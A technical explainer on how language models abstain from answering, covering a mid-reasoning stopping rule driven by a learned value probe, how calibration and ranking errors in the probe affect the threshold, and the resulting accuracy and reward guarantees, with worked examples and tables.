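# Abstaining on an imperfect value estimate: how errors in a learned probe shift the threshold and weaken the accuracy guarantees

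## Background: abstaining when the estimated chance of success is low

In selective prediction, a system declines some inputs so that the answers it does return are right more often. It usually scores how likely it is to be correct on each input and withholds its answer when the score is below a threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes this as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that scores the prediction. For language models, *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Google DeepMind built abstention into its mathematics agent Aletheia. According to InfoQ (2026), Aletheia was given ten unpublished research problems and produced proofs for six that experts judged publishable after minor revisions. On the other four, it returned "No solution found"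 or ran out of time.

Proofs that abstaining on low scores helps usually assume that the score equals the true probability of success. A score learned from data is never quite equal to it, and how much this matters depends on the kind of error and on how the operator chose the threshold.

### A maths problem and a teacher

Suppose students send maths problems to a service. The service can have a language model answer a problem at once, or pass the problem to a teacher, who answers later. The *value*, V, is the true probability that the model's answer will be correct, given the problem and whatever the model has generated so far.

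V changes as the text grows. This matters in *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a rule that stops a language model part-way through a *trace*, one complete run of its reasoning. The authors' slides use the prompt "What is half of 24?" as an example. At one point, the next symbol is either a division sign, with probability 0.82, or a multiplication sign, with probability 0.18. V would be 0.95 after the division sign and 0.27 after the multiplication sign. Just before the symbol appears, V is the weighted average of these values, 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.83.

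Nobody observes V directly, but the service can observe whether finished answers were right and learn a *value estimate*, V̂, from many such outcomes. In Davidov and colleagues' system, the estimate comes from a *probe*, a small network that reads the language model's internal activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

The *fallback reward*, r, is the value of abstaining on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An operator who sets r = 0.6 is indifferent between handing a problem to the teacher and letting the model answer with a 60% chance of being right. The operator would set r higher if the teacher were more reliable, and lower if the teacher took longer to respond or were paid more.

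Over many problems, the *abstention rate* is the share that the service passes on, and the *coverage* is the share that it answers. *Selective accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the problems it answered. The *expected reward*, J, combines them:

J = abstention rate × r + coverage × selective accuracy

Counts from *Theoria* (2026), which describes a pipeline that certifies some of a language model's solutions and declines the rest, can serve as a worked case. The model solved 155 of 185 problems, or 83.8%. The pipeline certified 105 solutions, of which 97 were correct, and declined 80, of which 58 were correct as well. The abstention rate is therefore 80/185 = 0.432 and the selective accuracy 97/105 = 0.924. With r = 0.6,

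J = 0.432 × 0.6 + 0.568 × 0.924 = 0.784.

Answering everything would have earned 0.838. Abstention raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points and still lost reward, because the declined problems had a success rate of 72.5% and the service would have traded each of them for 0.6. Declining all 80 pays only if r exceeds 0.725. At r = 0.9, for example, J rises to 0.914. (A finer score might do better at r = 0.6 too, by picking out the worst of the 80 and answering the others.)

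### The rule for one decision, and the price of getting it wrong

Now take a single problem, and suppose that the service passes it on with probability p. The expected reward is

p × r + (1 − p) × V = V + p × (r − V).

This is linear in p, so the best policy is to always pass the problem on if V is below r and always answer it if V is above r. At V = r the choice makes no difference. Chow's 1970 reject rule for classifiers has the same form, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates it in terms of losses. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ε, the classifier should reject when its probability of error exceeds ε. Setting ε = 1 − r gives the rule above.

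When the value is known exactly, the rule's expected reward on every problem is the larger of V and r. The rule therefore *dominates* always answering and always abstaining, meaning that it earns at least as much expected reward as either policy.

The formula also shows how much a wrong decision lowers the expected reward. The service gets V instead of r if it answers when it should have abstained, and r instead of V if it abstains when it should have answered, so the expected loss is |V − r| either way. With r = 0.6, answering a problem whose value is 0.58 loses 0.02, whereas answering one whose value is 0.10 loses 0.50. Abstaining on a problem that the model would almost certainly have solved, say V = 0.95, loses 0.35.

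Suppose the service applies the rule to V̂, with the threshold at r. The estimate then does harm only if V̂ and V fall on opposite sides of r. A small estimation error can cause this only when V is close to r, where a wrong decision loses little, so a large loss requires a large estimation error. Small losses can still add up if many problems are near the threshold. For example, a thousand mistakes that lose 0.02 each lose as much in total as forty that lose 0.50 each.

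### Two ways to set the threshold

A real service compares V̂ with some number T, and it has to get T from somewhere.

If the operator knows r, the obvious choice is T = r. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test instructions with explicit payoffs: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, or 9 points when t = 0.9. Answering has a positive expected score when V − (1 − V) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to V > t. If one rescales the payoffs so that a mistake earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns exactly t, so the stated confidence target is equivalent to a fallback reward.

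Setting T = r works only if the estimates are calibrated near r. If attempts at problems with an estimate of 0.65 succeed half the time, a service with r = 0.6 answers all of these problems and loses an average of 0.10 on each. Errors far from r matter much less. For example, an estimate of 0.85 for a problem whose value is 0.95 doesn't change the decision.

Often nobody can say what r should be. Franc and colleagues point to applications in which the losses from errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers cases where the limit is how fast someone can process the refused inputs. Suppose that the teacher has time for three problems in ten. The service can then run the probe on a *held-out set*, labelled data not used to train the probe, sort the estimates, and place T so that 30% of them lie below it.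 Which problems fall in the bottom 30% depends only on the order of the estimates, so it makes no difference whether T comes out at 0.41 or 0.83.

A common variant fixes an error budget instead of a share. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), operators usually name a maximum tolerable error rate, such as 5%, and look for the highest coverage within it. The operator needs the held-out labels to count errors among the answered cases, but again sets T from data and not from r.

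If the value were known exactly, the choice between these procedures would be a matter of convenience. Franc and colleagues prove that a fixed rejection cost, a cap on the error rate and a floor on coverage all lead to an optimal rule that abstains when the probability of error exceeds a cut-off, and that only the cut-off differs. With an imperfect estimate, the procedures are no longer equivalent. Davidov and colleagues observe that distorting V̂ without changing its order does not affect selective accuracy when the operator targets an abstention rate, but that the accuracy of its values matters when the operator sets r directly.

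Targeting a share avoids the need for trustworthy numbers, but it carries its own risk because it doesn't check whether the refused problems were worth refusing. A teacher with time for three problems in ten may well receive some that the model would have solved nine times out of ten.

### Calibration and ranking

An estimate is *calibrated* if, among the problems that receive the estimate p, a share p are answered correctly. For example, if 100 events each have a prediction of 0.6, one expects roughly 60 to occur (Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*). The *ranking* is the order in which the estimates place the problems, regardless of their exact values. An estimator can be calibrated but rank problems poorly, or the reverse.

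Suppose the service receives five kinds of problem equally often, with values 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20, and r = 0.6. The overall success rate, or base rate, is 0.64. One estimator outputs 0.64 for every problem, and another outputs the square of the true value. The table gives the expected reward J for each estimator under both ways of setting the threshold.

| Estimator | Estimates for the five kinds | J with T = r = 0.6 | J when refusing two problems in five |
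|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Base rate | 0.64 for all | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Squared value | 0.90, 0.72, 0.49, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The constant estimate of 0.64 is perfectly calibrated, because 64% of the problems that receive it succeed. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses the same example to show that calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. With T = 0.6, the service answers every problem and its average reward is the base rate. If it has to refuse two problems in five, it can only pick them at random, and it does slightly worse than if it had answered them all.

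The squared value has the opposite fault. It ranks the problems perfectly, so a service that refuses the lowest two-fifths refuses exactly the right ones. But an estimate of 0.6 corresponds to a true value of about 0.77, so a service that sets T = 0.6 wrongly refuses the problems with a true value of 0.70. Each wrong refusal loses 0.10, and these problems are a fifth of the total, so J falls by 0.02.

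The squared value is also easier to repair than the constant, since taking the square root corrects it completely. More generally, an operator with labelled data can fit an increasing curve from estimates to observed success rates and read the corrected estimate off the curve. This helps a service that thresholds at r, but not one that refuses a set share of cases, because, as Rabanser and Papernot show, an order-preserving correction doesn't change which cases that service accepts. No such curve can repair the constant, because it doesn't distinguish between problems.

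If the estimate is calibrated, a service with T = r does at least as well on average as one that answers every problem or one that passes every problem on, however coarse the estimate. Among the problems that receive an estimate p, answering earns p on average and passing on earns r, so the service collects the larger of the two from each such group. A perfect ranking with distorted numbers doesn't guarantee this. If every problem had a value of 0.70, the squared estimate would be 0.49 throughout, and the service would pass every problem on for 0.60 each, when answering would earn 0.70 on average.

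Common measures of quality mix the two properties. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* writes the mean squared error of a probability estimate as the variance of the outcomes, minus a term for how much the estimate separates likely successes from likely failures, plus a term for lack of calibration. In the example above, the error is 0.23 for the constant, 0.19 for the squared value and 0.16 for the exact value, which still has some error because individual outcomes vary. An operator who saw only these totals could not tell that the constant fails to separate the problems while the squared value separates them but gives the wrong probabilities, and this difference determines which way of setting T an estimate can support.

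### How an estimate goes wrong

Learned estimates have less regular errors than a constant or a square. The most familiar is random noise. Suppose two problems both have a value of 0.70 but receive estimates of 0.78 and 0.57. With T = 0.6, the service abstains on the second even though its value is above the threshold. Noise distorts the ranking of problems, and it also worsens calibration because the highest estimates tend to be ones that noise has raised.

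Suppose a uniform bias makes every estimate 0.1 too high. A problem with a true value of 0.55 then gets an estimate of 0.65, so a service with T = r = 0.6 answers it. The bias doesn't change how the problems rank, so a service that refuses a fixed share of them still refuses the same ones.

Bias can also differ between groups of cases. Suppose the estimates are 0.1 too high on algebra and 0.1 too low on geometry. An algebra problem with a value of 0.55 then scores 0.65, and a geometry problem with a value of 0.65 scores 0.55. Both decisions at T = 0.6 are wrong, and the two problems are ranked in the wrong order, so neither way of setting the threshold corrects the error. A check on the pooled data can miss this. If algebra and geometry are equally common at every level of the estimate, the two biases cancel and the probe looks perfectly calibrated. As an example of uneven treatment in practice,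 Wen and colleagues cite a test in which language models abstained less often on questions about elections in Africa and Asia, although a difference in abstention rates does not by itself show that the underlying estimates were biased.

Finally, the data can change after deployment. A service may train its probe and choose its threshold on school exercises, then start receiving olympiad problems. Rabanser and Papernot examine a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images, and note that such a shift typically worsens both calibration and ranking. The abstention rate can also change, since a threshold set above 30% of the old estimates may be above half of the new ones. A held-out set collected before the shift cannot reveal these changes.

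## Stopping a language model mid-reasoning: which guarantees survive estimation error

A system that can stop a reasoning trace at any token checks its value estimate hundreds of times, and a single estimate below the threshold ends the trace. It therefore has many more chances to err than a system that decides once per problem. Davidov and colleagues prove that this stopping rule beats several alternatives when it uses the exact value. With a learned estimate, the guarantee relative to never stopping weakens only slightly when the error is small. But compared with using the exact value, even an arbitrarily small error can lose a quarter of the reward for a correct answer.

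Before each token, the system checks V for the text so far. If V is below r, the system stops the model and collects the fallback reward. Otherwise the model writes its next token as usual. The paper treats this as a reinforcement-learning problem in which "abstain" is an extra token the model may choose. The rewards are 1, 0 and r as before, and generating tokens does not reduce the reward. The general version also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, but that penalty is zero in everything below. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three rewards to train the model itself to fall back, without a separate estimate or threshold.

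### The guarantees for exact values

Most of the theory depends on Lemma 4.1 (value dominance). At every point a trace can reach before it ends, the expected reward of following the rule from there is at least r and at least V, the expected reward of letting the model finish.

In the "half of 24" example, the improvement comes from stopping after the multiplication sign, where V is 0.27, below r = 0.6. If the rule never stops after the division sign, its expected reward before the operator is generated is 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.89, compared with 0.83 for always letting the model finish.

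The proof works backwards from the end of the trace. At the last position the model can only end its answer or abstain, so the reward under the rule is the larger of r and V. One position earlier, if V is below r, the model abstains and the reward is r, which is more than V. If V is at least r, the model writes another token, and the expected reward is an average over the possible next tokens of the expected reward under the rule after each. Each term is at least the value of letting the model finish from there, so the average is at least V, which is at least r. The same argument applies to each earlier position, back to the prompt.

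Applying the lemma at the prompt gives Proposition 4.2. Averaged over problems, J under the rule is at least as high as if the model always finished, and at least r, which is what a system gets by abstaining on everything. The rule does strictly better than always finishing whenever the model has some chance of reaching a text with V below r. These results hold even if the base model (the language model without the rule) performs poorly.

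Some systems check a trace only once, at a fixed position. An early check misses traces that go wrong later. For example, a system that checks only at token 50 misses a trace whose value drops from 0.8 to 0.1 at token 120. A late check has an advantage because a trace that looked poor earlier may have recovered by then. Suppose r = 0.6 and a trace has a value of 0.5 at token 50. By token 100 its value will be either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The rule stops at token 50 and earns 0.6. A system that checks only at token 100 continues in the good case and abstains in the bad one, so it earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

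Proposition 4.4 accounts for this with a recovery term. The rule earns at least as much as a single check at position k, minus

E[1{stopped before k} × max(V at the check − r, 0)].

Here E is the average over traces, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the term is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15, which equals the shortfall.

The recovery term is zero if the single check happens at the prompt, since the rule can't stop any earlier. So the rule always does at least as well as a system that decides from the prompt alone. The term is also zero if low values never climb back above r by position k. Davidov and colleagues conclude on their slides that the rule "beats every fixed position", but this holds only under these conditions.

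The no-recovery condition is very hard to meet for late positions. V at any point is the average of the values that may follow it, so V is a *martingale*, which *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) also proves for reasoning traces. If the rule stops a group of traces at a value of 0.5, half of them would have ended correct, with their values rising on the way. Only traces with values near zero rarely recover. A single check at position k earns the average of max(r, V), and as long as the traces are still running, this average can't fall as k moves later. J doesn't count tokens, so by that measure the best time to decide is just before the answer ends. The rule may earn less than such a late check, but it saves tokens.

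Proposition 4.7 gives conditions under which no abstaining policy does better than the rule. It requires the base model to be optimal, meaning that no other model earns a higher expected reward without abstaining. The proof shows that, from any text it can reach, an optimal model writes only continuations that earn the highest reward still available. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model's value is therefore 1 if any correct answer fits within the length limit and 0 otherwise. This value never changes during a trace, so the rule abstains either at the prompt or not at all. Real models are far from optimal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models in the paper, solves 88% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K dataset and 43% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench.

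The remaining result, Proposition 4.9, limits how much the rule can gain. Suppose that no single token changes V by more than L. When the rule stops a trace part-way through, V was at least r one token earlier, so it is at most L below r now. Stopping gains r − V, which is therefore at most L. If the rule abstains at the prompt, there is no earlier token, and the gain can be as large as r. Let α be the abstention rate and α₁ the share of problems on which the rule abstains at the prompt. The improvement in J over never stopping is at most

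α₁ × r + (α − α₁) × L.

For example, if r = 0.6, L = 0.05, and the rule abstains on 10% of problems at the prompt and stops another 20% later, the limit is 0.07. Only 0.01 of this comes from the later stops. When V falls slowly, the rule stops just below r, where finishing is worth almost as much as the fallback. Larger gains from later stops require sudden drops in V, like the fall from 0.83 to 0.27 after the wrong operator.

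### Learning the value from finished traces

Davidov and colleagues train the probe on many finished traces whose answers they have checked. The reward comes only at the end, so V at any point in a trace is the probability that the final answer will be correct. Every token in a trace therefore gets the same label, 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The probe is a two-layer network with about 10,000 parameters that takes the model's last-layer activations as input. The training loss at each token is the cross-entropy, which is −log V̂ if the final answer was correct and −log(1 − V̂) if it was wrong.

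To see why this recovers V, consider all the traces that pass through one particular text. A share V of them succeed, so the average loss there is

−V × log V̂ − (1 − V) × log(1 − V̂).

Setting the derivative with respect to V̂ to zero gives V/V̂ = (1 − V)/(1 − V̂), whose only solution is V̂ = V. Labels of 0 and 1 are therefore enough to learn a probability, without anyone having to judge a half-finished trace.

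The probe's training labels have to record whether the final answer is correct, because the answer a model would give if interrupted can be a poor predictor of its final one. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into reasoning traces at 90 points where the model already had the right answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct in only 32.2% of cases, but when it continued reasoning, it was correct in 93.6%. A probe trained on interrupted answers would tend to give such traces low estimates, and a system that used it would stop many of them.

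The proof that training recovers V for every text assumes *realizability*, which means that some setting of the probe's parameters reproduces V exactly. This can fail because the activations at one token don't retain everything in the text that bears on success. The probe's best possible output is then the average of V over all texts that produce the same activations. Realizability can also fail if the probe is too small a network to extract information that the activations do contain. Even if realizability holds, the proof concerns the minimum of the expected loss, whereas actual training uses a finite set of traces and may not reach that minimum.

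If the probe can't represent V, the loss also introduces a bias, because it has one term per token and so gives long traces more weight. Davidov and colleagues note that wrong traces tend to be longer. Suppose 50 traces succeed after 100 tokens, 50 fail after 300, and the probe can't tell the tokens apart. During the first 100 tokens, when all the traces are still running, the true value is 0.5. But only 5,000 of the 20,000 tokens belong to successful traces, so the loss is lowest at V̂ = 0.25. With r = 0.4, the system would abstain on all 100 problems at the start.

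Another problem is that the rule stops at the first low estimate. Suppose a trace has a value of 0.8 throughout, and at each token noise has an independent 1% chance of pushing the estimate below r = 0.6. Over 200 tokens, the rule has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of stopping this trace, which loses 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. In practice, errors at neighbouring tokens are probably similar, which would make a mistaken stop less likely, but the rule would still stop too often. An estimate can be calibrated over all tokens and still be too low at the tokens where the rule stops. Davidov and colleagues find some miscalibration at the stopping point in every setting they examine, so they distinguish the threshold T on the estimate from the fallback reward it effectively corresponds to.

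### What errors cost compared with never stopping

The proof of Proposition 4.9 contains an identity that remains true when the estimate is wrong. Imagine running every trace to its end and marking where the rule would have stopped it. On a stopped trace, the system gets r instead of the 1 or 0 that the finished answer would have earned. Nothing changes on the other traces. Now group the stopped traces by their text at the stop. Within each group, the share that would have succeeded is V, by the definition of V. Hence

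gain over never stopping = E[(r − V at the stop) × 1{stopped}].

The grouping works because the decision to stop depends only on the text so far. The identity therefore holds for any such rule, including a threshold on a bad probe or a rule that stops every trace at token 500. Zhou and colleagues prove a counterpart for rules that stop the reasoning early and give an answer, replacing r with the probability that this answer is correct.

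Davidov and colleagues use the identity only for exact values. The consequences below are derivations made here, and do not appear in their paper.

Let s be the share of stopped traces that would have reached a correct answer. The average V at the stop is s, so the gain is α × (r − s). A rule that stops any traces therefore beats never stopping exactly when s is below r. For example, if the rule stops 30% of traces, 40% of these would have succeeded, and r = 0.6, the gain is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06. The rule can beat never stopping even when individual estimates are badly wrong, as long as s is below r.

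Suppose that every estimate V̂ is within ε of the true value V, and that the rule stops a trace when V̂ is below a threshold r. V is then below r + ε at every stop, so each stop loses less than ε, and the total loss compared with never stopping is at most ε × α, where α is the abstention rate. With ε = 0.05 and α = 30%, this is 0.015, regardless of how long the traces are. However, ε can easily exceed the possible gain from stopping. If no token moves V by more than 0.02, an exact rule gains at most 0.02 from each stop after the prompt, while a rule using an estimate with ε = 0.05 can lose up to 0.05.

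The guarantee of earning at least r weakens too. The system starts on a problem only if V̂ is at least r at the prompt, so V is at least r − ε. Stopping later can lose up to another ε, so J is at least r − 2ε. This bound is nearly tight. Suppose r = 0.6, ε = 0.05, and a problem has a value of 0.55 and an estimate of 0.60. With probability 0.846, the trace reaches a text whose value is 0.65 but whose estimate is just below 0.60. Otherwise it ends with a wrong answer. The rule stops the trace if it reaches that text, so it earns 0.846 × 0.6 = 0.508 on average, close to the bound of 0.5. Abstaining at the prompt would have earned 0.6.

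An operator who knows ε can lower the threshold to r − ε. The rule then stops only when the true value is below r, which restores full dominance over never stopping. However, some traces with values between r − 2ε and r continue even though stopping them would earn slightly more.

Lowering the threshold doesn't bring back the guarantee of earning r, because the system may now start on a problem with a value as low as r − 2ε. The operator could restore the guarantee by requiring an estimate of at least r + ε at the prompt and afterwards stopping only if the estimate falls below r − ε. But the system would then refuse some problems with values of almost r + 2ε, and could do worse than never stopping.

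Overestimates alone can't make the rule worse than never stopping, however large they are, because V is then no higher than V̂ at any stop, and V̂ is below r. At the extreme, a probe that always outputs 1 never stops a trace. This can still be worse than always abstaining, since with a base accuracy of 0.43 and r = 0.5 it earns 0.43 instead of 0.5. Underestimates can make the rule much worse than never stopping. A probe that always outputs 0 abstains on every problem, which loses 0.38 if r = 0.5 and the base accuracy is 0.88. Both the extra weight of long traces in training and acting on the first low estimate can make the rule stop when V is too high to justify it.

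### What errors cost compared with the exact rule

Never stopping is a weak baseline for a system with a trained probe. We would also like using a good estimate to earn nearly as much reward as using the exact value, but this isn't always the case.

Suppose V = r = 0.5, the next token will change V to 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the trace will then continue long enough for the rule to stop it. Since V isn't below r, the exact rule lets the model write the token. If V rises to 1, the model finishes and earns 1. If V falls to 0, the rule stops the model and it earns 0.5. The average reward is 0.75. But if the probe outputs 0.499 before the token, the system stops immediately and earns 0.5. This error of 0.001 lowers the average reward by 0.25, and an underestimate of one millionth would lower it by the same amount.

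In a one-off decision, the same error loses nothing, because answering and abstaining are both worth 0.5. More generally, an error of ε in such a decision loses at most ε. Letting a trace continue keeps the option to stop it later, whereas a one-off decision to answer is final. This option is worth most when V is near r and about to change. Mid-reasoning, a slight underestimate at V = r can lose up to r × (1 − r), which is 0.24 at r = 0.6 and 0.09 at r = 0.9. The total loss depends on how many traces have V close to r while their outcome is still undecided.

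The example is consistent with the bound of ε × α, because never stopping also earns 0.5 here. The loss is large only relative to the exact rule, which is itself erratic near r. If V were 0.49, the exact rule would stop and earn 0.5, although waiting for one more token would earn 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745. A probe that mistakenly output 0.51 would do better than an exact one. This happens because the rule compares r with the value of always finishing, which leaves out the option of stopping later.

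Davidov and colleagues state a condition that an optimal policy must meet, in which the value of continuing includes the option of abstaining later. They argue that their rule meets it, but in that argument they assign no value to continuing beyond the point where the rule stops. If the system can still abstain one token later, then by Lemma 4.1 continuing is worth at least r unless the trace might end at that token. With no penalty per token, an optimal policy would have almost no reason to stop early. In their summary for lay readers on the poster page, Davidov and colleagues describe the rule more carefully, as optimal "under idealized assumptions".

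One remedy is to penalise each token and compare the value of stopping with the value of continuing, which includes the option of stopping later. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) analyse this comparison for rules that cut the reasoning short and have the model answer with what it has so far. The best such rule stops when the probability that the current answer is correct is at least as high as the expected reward, after token penalties, of generating another step and then acting optimally. (Their own system learns a probability of stopping after each step, from training that rewards accuracy and penalises length, and doesn't estimate the value of continuing.) Because the value of continuing differs from one text to another, a fixed threshold can't replace it. Ehab and colleagues prove that the optimal rule's reward can be any multiple of the best fixed threshold's, even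 if the system knows exactly how likely the current answer is to be correct. Their theorem doesn't carry over directly to abstention, where stopping yields a fixed reward instead of an answer, but in both settings a fixed threshold doesn't account for how much the outlook might improve.

A rule that does estimate the value of continuing is less sensitive to tiny errors. *CC-AOS* (2026), which covers learned rules for stopping problems with a limited number of steps, shows that the loss relative to the optimal rule is at most twice the sum of the errors at each step. The error at a step is the largest gap between the estimated value of continuing and the average of the estimates one step later. The loss shrinks to zero as the errors do, which rules out a jump like the 0.25 above. But the bound grows with the number of steps. An error of 0.001 at each of 500 tokens allows a loss of 1, the whole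 difference between a correct answer and a wrong one. The bound of ε × α is much smaller, but only because it is relative to never stopping, which is an easier standard to meet than the optimal rule.

### A test based on stop rates

In practice, an operator can't verify that every estimate is within ε of the truth. Cross-entropy training reduces the average loss but doesn't limit the largest error. However, whether the rule beats never stopping depends only on s, the share of stopped traces that would have ended correct. The operator can measure s by letting the model finish a held-out set of traces, identifying those the rule would have stopped, and calculating the fraction of them that ended correct.

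The same condition can be written in terms of how often the rule stops each kind of trace. Let p be the base accuracy, a the stop rate among traces that would succeed, and b the stop rate among traces that would fail. Then

s = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

and s is below r exactly when

b/a > (1 − r) × p / (r × (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), divided by r/(1 − r). The table shows the value that b/a must exceed at three base accuracies from the paper: 0.16 for Phi-3-mini on OlympiadBench, 0.43 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OlympiadBench, and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K.

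| Base accuracy p | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.43 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.88 | 17 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

At p = 0.43 and r = 0.5, a system that stops traces at random has a ratio of 1 and passes, because abstaining is worth more than an average attempt. Passing is therefore not evidence that the probe works. Comparing the rule with always abstaining is more informative here. Since J − r = coverage × (selective accuracy − r), the rule beats always abstaining exactly when its selective accuracy is above r.

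At p = 0.88 and r = 0.5, the test is much harder to pass. Out of 1,000 traces, 880 would succeed and 120 would fail. A rule that stops 60 of the failing traces and 44 of the succeeding ones has stop rates of 50% and 5%, so it is 10 times as likely to stop a failing trace as a succeeding one. The gain is 0.104 × (0.5 − 0.423) = 0.008. If the rule stops 70 succeeding traces instead of 44, the ratio of stop rates is still 6.3, but the gain becomes a loss of 0.005. Measuring a gain this small requires a large held-out set. With 104 stopped traces, the observed 42% that would have succeeded has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be above the break-even point of 50%.

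Davidov and colleagues report 1 − s, the share of stopped traces that would have been wrong. This share exceeds the base error rate in all their settings, so b/a is above 1. That is enough to pass the test if r is at least p. But for the Qwen model on GSM8K with r = 0.5, the share would have to exceed one half to pass, while the base error rate is only 12%.

An operator also cannot expect even an exact rule to stop every failing trace early, because a trace that fails may have had a good chance of success for most of its length. Zhou and colleagues took 12 traces that had reached a correct answer and later lost it, and sampled four new continuations of each from the point where the answer was still correct. Of these continuations, 47.9% ended correct. Such sampling also lets an operator estimate V at individual stops, but requires generating more text.

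A pass applies only to the average over the held-out problems. With exact values, the rule does at least as well on every problem as never stopping, but a rule that passes the test might gain on algebra and lose on geometry.

If the values are exact, the rule can also stop only a limited share of the traces that would have succeeded. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* for a related method, in which V is the probability that the finished text will be safe and the system redraws any token that takes V below a threshold c. Among traces that would end well without intervention, the share whose value ever falls below c is at most c/(1 − c) times the average of (1 − p)/p over those traces, where p is the probability of success for each trace's prompt. The proof uses (1 − V)/V divided by its starting value. Among traces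 that end well, this ratio is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, so it reaches a level m with probability at most 1/m.

A prompt's share of the traces that end well is proportional to its p, so averaging (1 − p)/p over those traces gives the same expression with the overall base accuracy in place of p. With c = r, the limit is then the reciprocal of the ratio in the table. For p = 0.88 and r = 0.5, it is 13.6%. Einbinder and colleagues point out that a learned estimate may not be a martingale, so the guarantee can fail. The limit is still useful for checking a system that sets T = r. If, at these values, the system stops clearly more than 13.6% of the traces that would have succeeded, its estimates can't be exact, and it does worse than never stopping, even if it also stops every trace that would have failed.

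## Testing the stopping rule with rescaled and noisy estimates

An operator can rarely measure the errors in a probe's estimates, but can distort the estimates on purpose and see how much worse the stopping rule performs. Davidov and colleagues ran several such checks alongside their main experiments and found that their probe ranks traces well and that moderate noise does little harm to the ranking. These findings are less useful to an operator who knows r and sets T = r, because Davidov and colleagues chose T in these checks to reach a target abstention rate.

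### Two models and two sets of maths problems

The experiments use two small models from 2024: Phi-3-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion, which the experiments section calls Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Phi-3 solves 87% of the GSM8K problems, almost as many as Qwen, and both do far worse on OlympiadBench. Davidov and colleagues kept a fifth of the data for testing and trained the probes five times with different random seeds. The spread across the five runs shows how much the results depend on chance in training, but not how much they depend on which problems were in the test set, since every run used the same split.

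The stopping rule was compared with three methods that decide once per trace whether to abstain: a probe of the same design, the model's own answer to "Can you correctly answer this question?", and a copy of the model fine-tuned to abstain. Each method decided either from the prompt alone or at a fixed position, token 20 on GSM8K and token 100 on OlympiadBench.

The stopping rule had the highest selective accuracy at every abstention rate. On OlympiadBench at 90% abstention, Phi-3's remaining answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 34% for the best baseline. For Qwen, the figures were 91% and 75%. On GSM8K, both models' selective accuracy rose from 92% at 10% abstention to 99% at 90%.

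On GSM8K at 70% abstention, the best check at token 20 left Phi-3 at 87.1% accuracy, no better than answering everything, while the stopping rule reached 97.5%. The rule's advantage comes from checking at every token, including the last few, where a wrong answer is easiest to spot. At abstention rates of 60–80%, it stops traces after 16 to 34 tokens on average, but any trace it lets finish has passed every check. Out of 1,000 Phi-3 traces, 130 would fail. At 70% abstention, the rule stops all but about 8 of them, but it also stops roughly 580 of the 870 that would succeed.

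Davidov and colleagues don't compare the stopping rule with a baseline that scores a finished answer. That comparison would show how much accuracy the rule gives up to save tokens, because a check just before the end earns at least as much reward as the rule when values are exact and tokens carry no penalty. They do report that, at 10% abstention, the rule keeps 63–86% of the token savings of a probe that decides from the prompt. At 90% abstention, it keeps 92–95%.

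Two 2026 studies test related rules on newer models, but neither stops traces because they are likely to fail, so it remains unclear how well the 2024 results apply to these models. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses probes on Qwen3-4B to stop reasoning once the answer has settled, and a single generic probe does well across tasks. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* audits rules that stop when an answer seems ready. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4% when answering directly, but 46.5% and 45.9% under two of these rules, which also used more tokens. In the same audit, further reasoning turned correct answers into wrong ones at rates of up to 20.6%, so newer models also have traces that go wrong late.

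### What the accuracies are worth at a fixed fallback reward

Selective accuracy leaves out what abstaining is worth. The published figures are enough to fill this in for any r. Let p be the base accuracy, α the abstention rate, S the selective accuracy and s the share of stopped traces that would have been correct. Every trace that would succeed either finishes or gets stopped, so

p = (1 − α) × S + α × s.

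For Qwen on GSM8K at 10% abstention, s = (0.88 − 0.9 × 0.92)/0.1 = 0.52. The table lists s for other results, calculated the same way, along with the expected reward J at r = 0.5. Because the inputs are rounded, s could be off by almost 0.1 in the first two rows and by about 0.01 or less in the others.

| Model and dataset | α | S | s | J with the rule | J if never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
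| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
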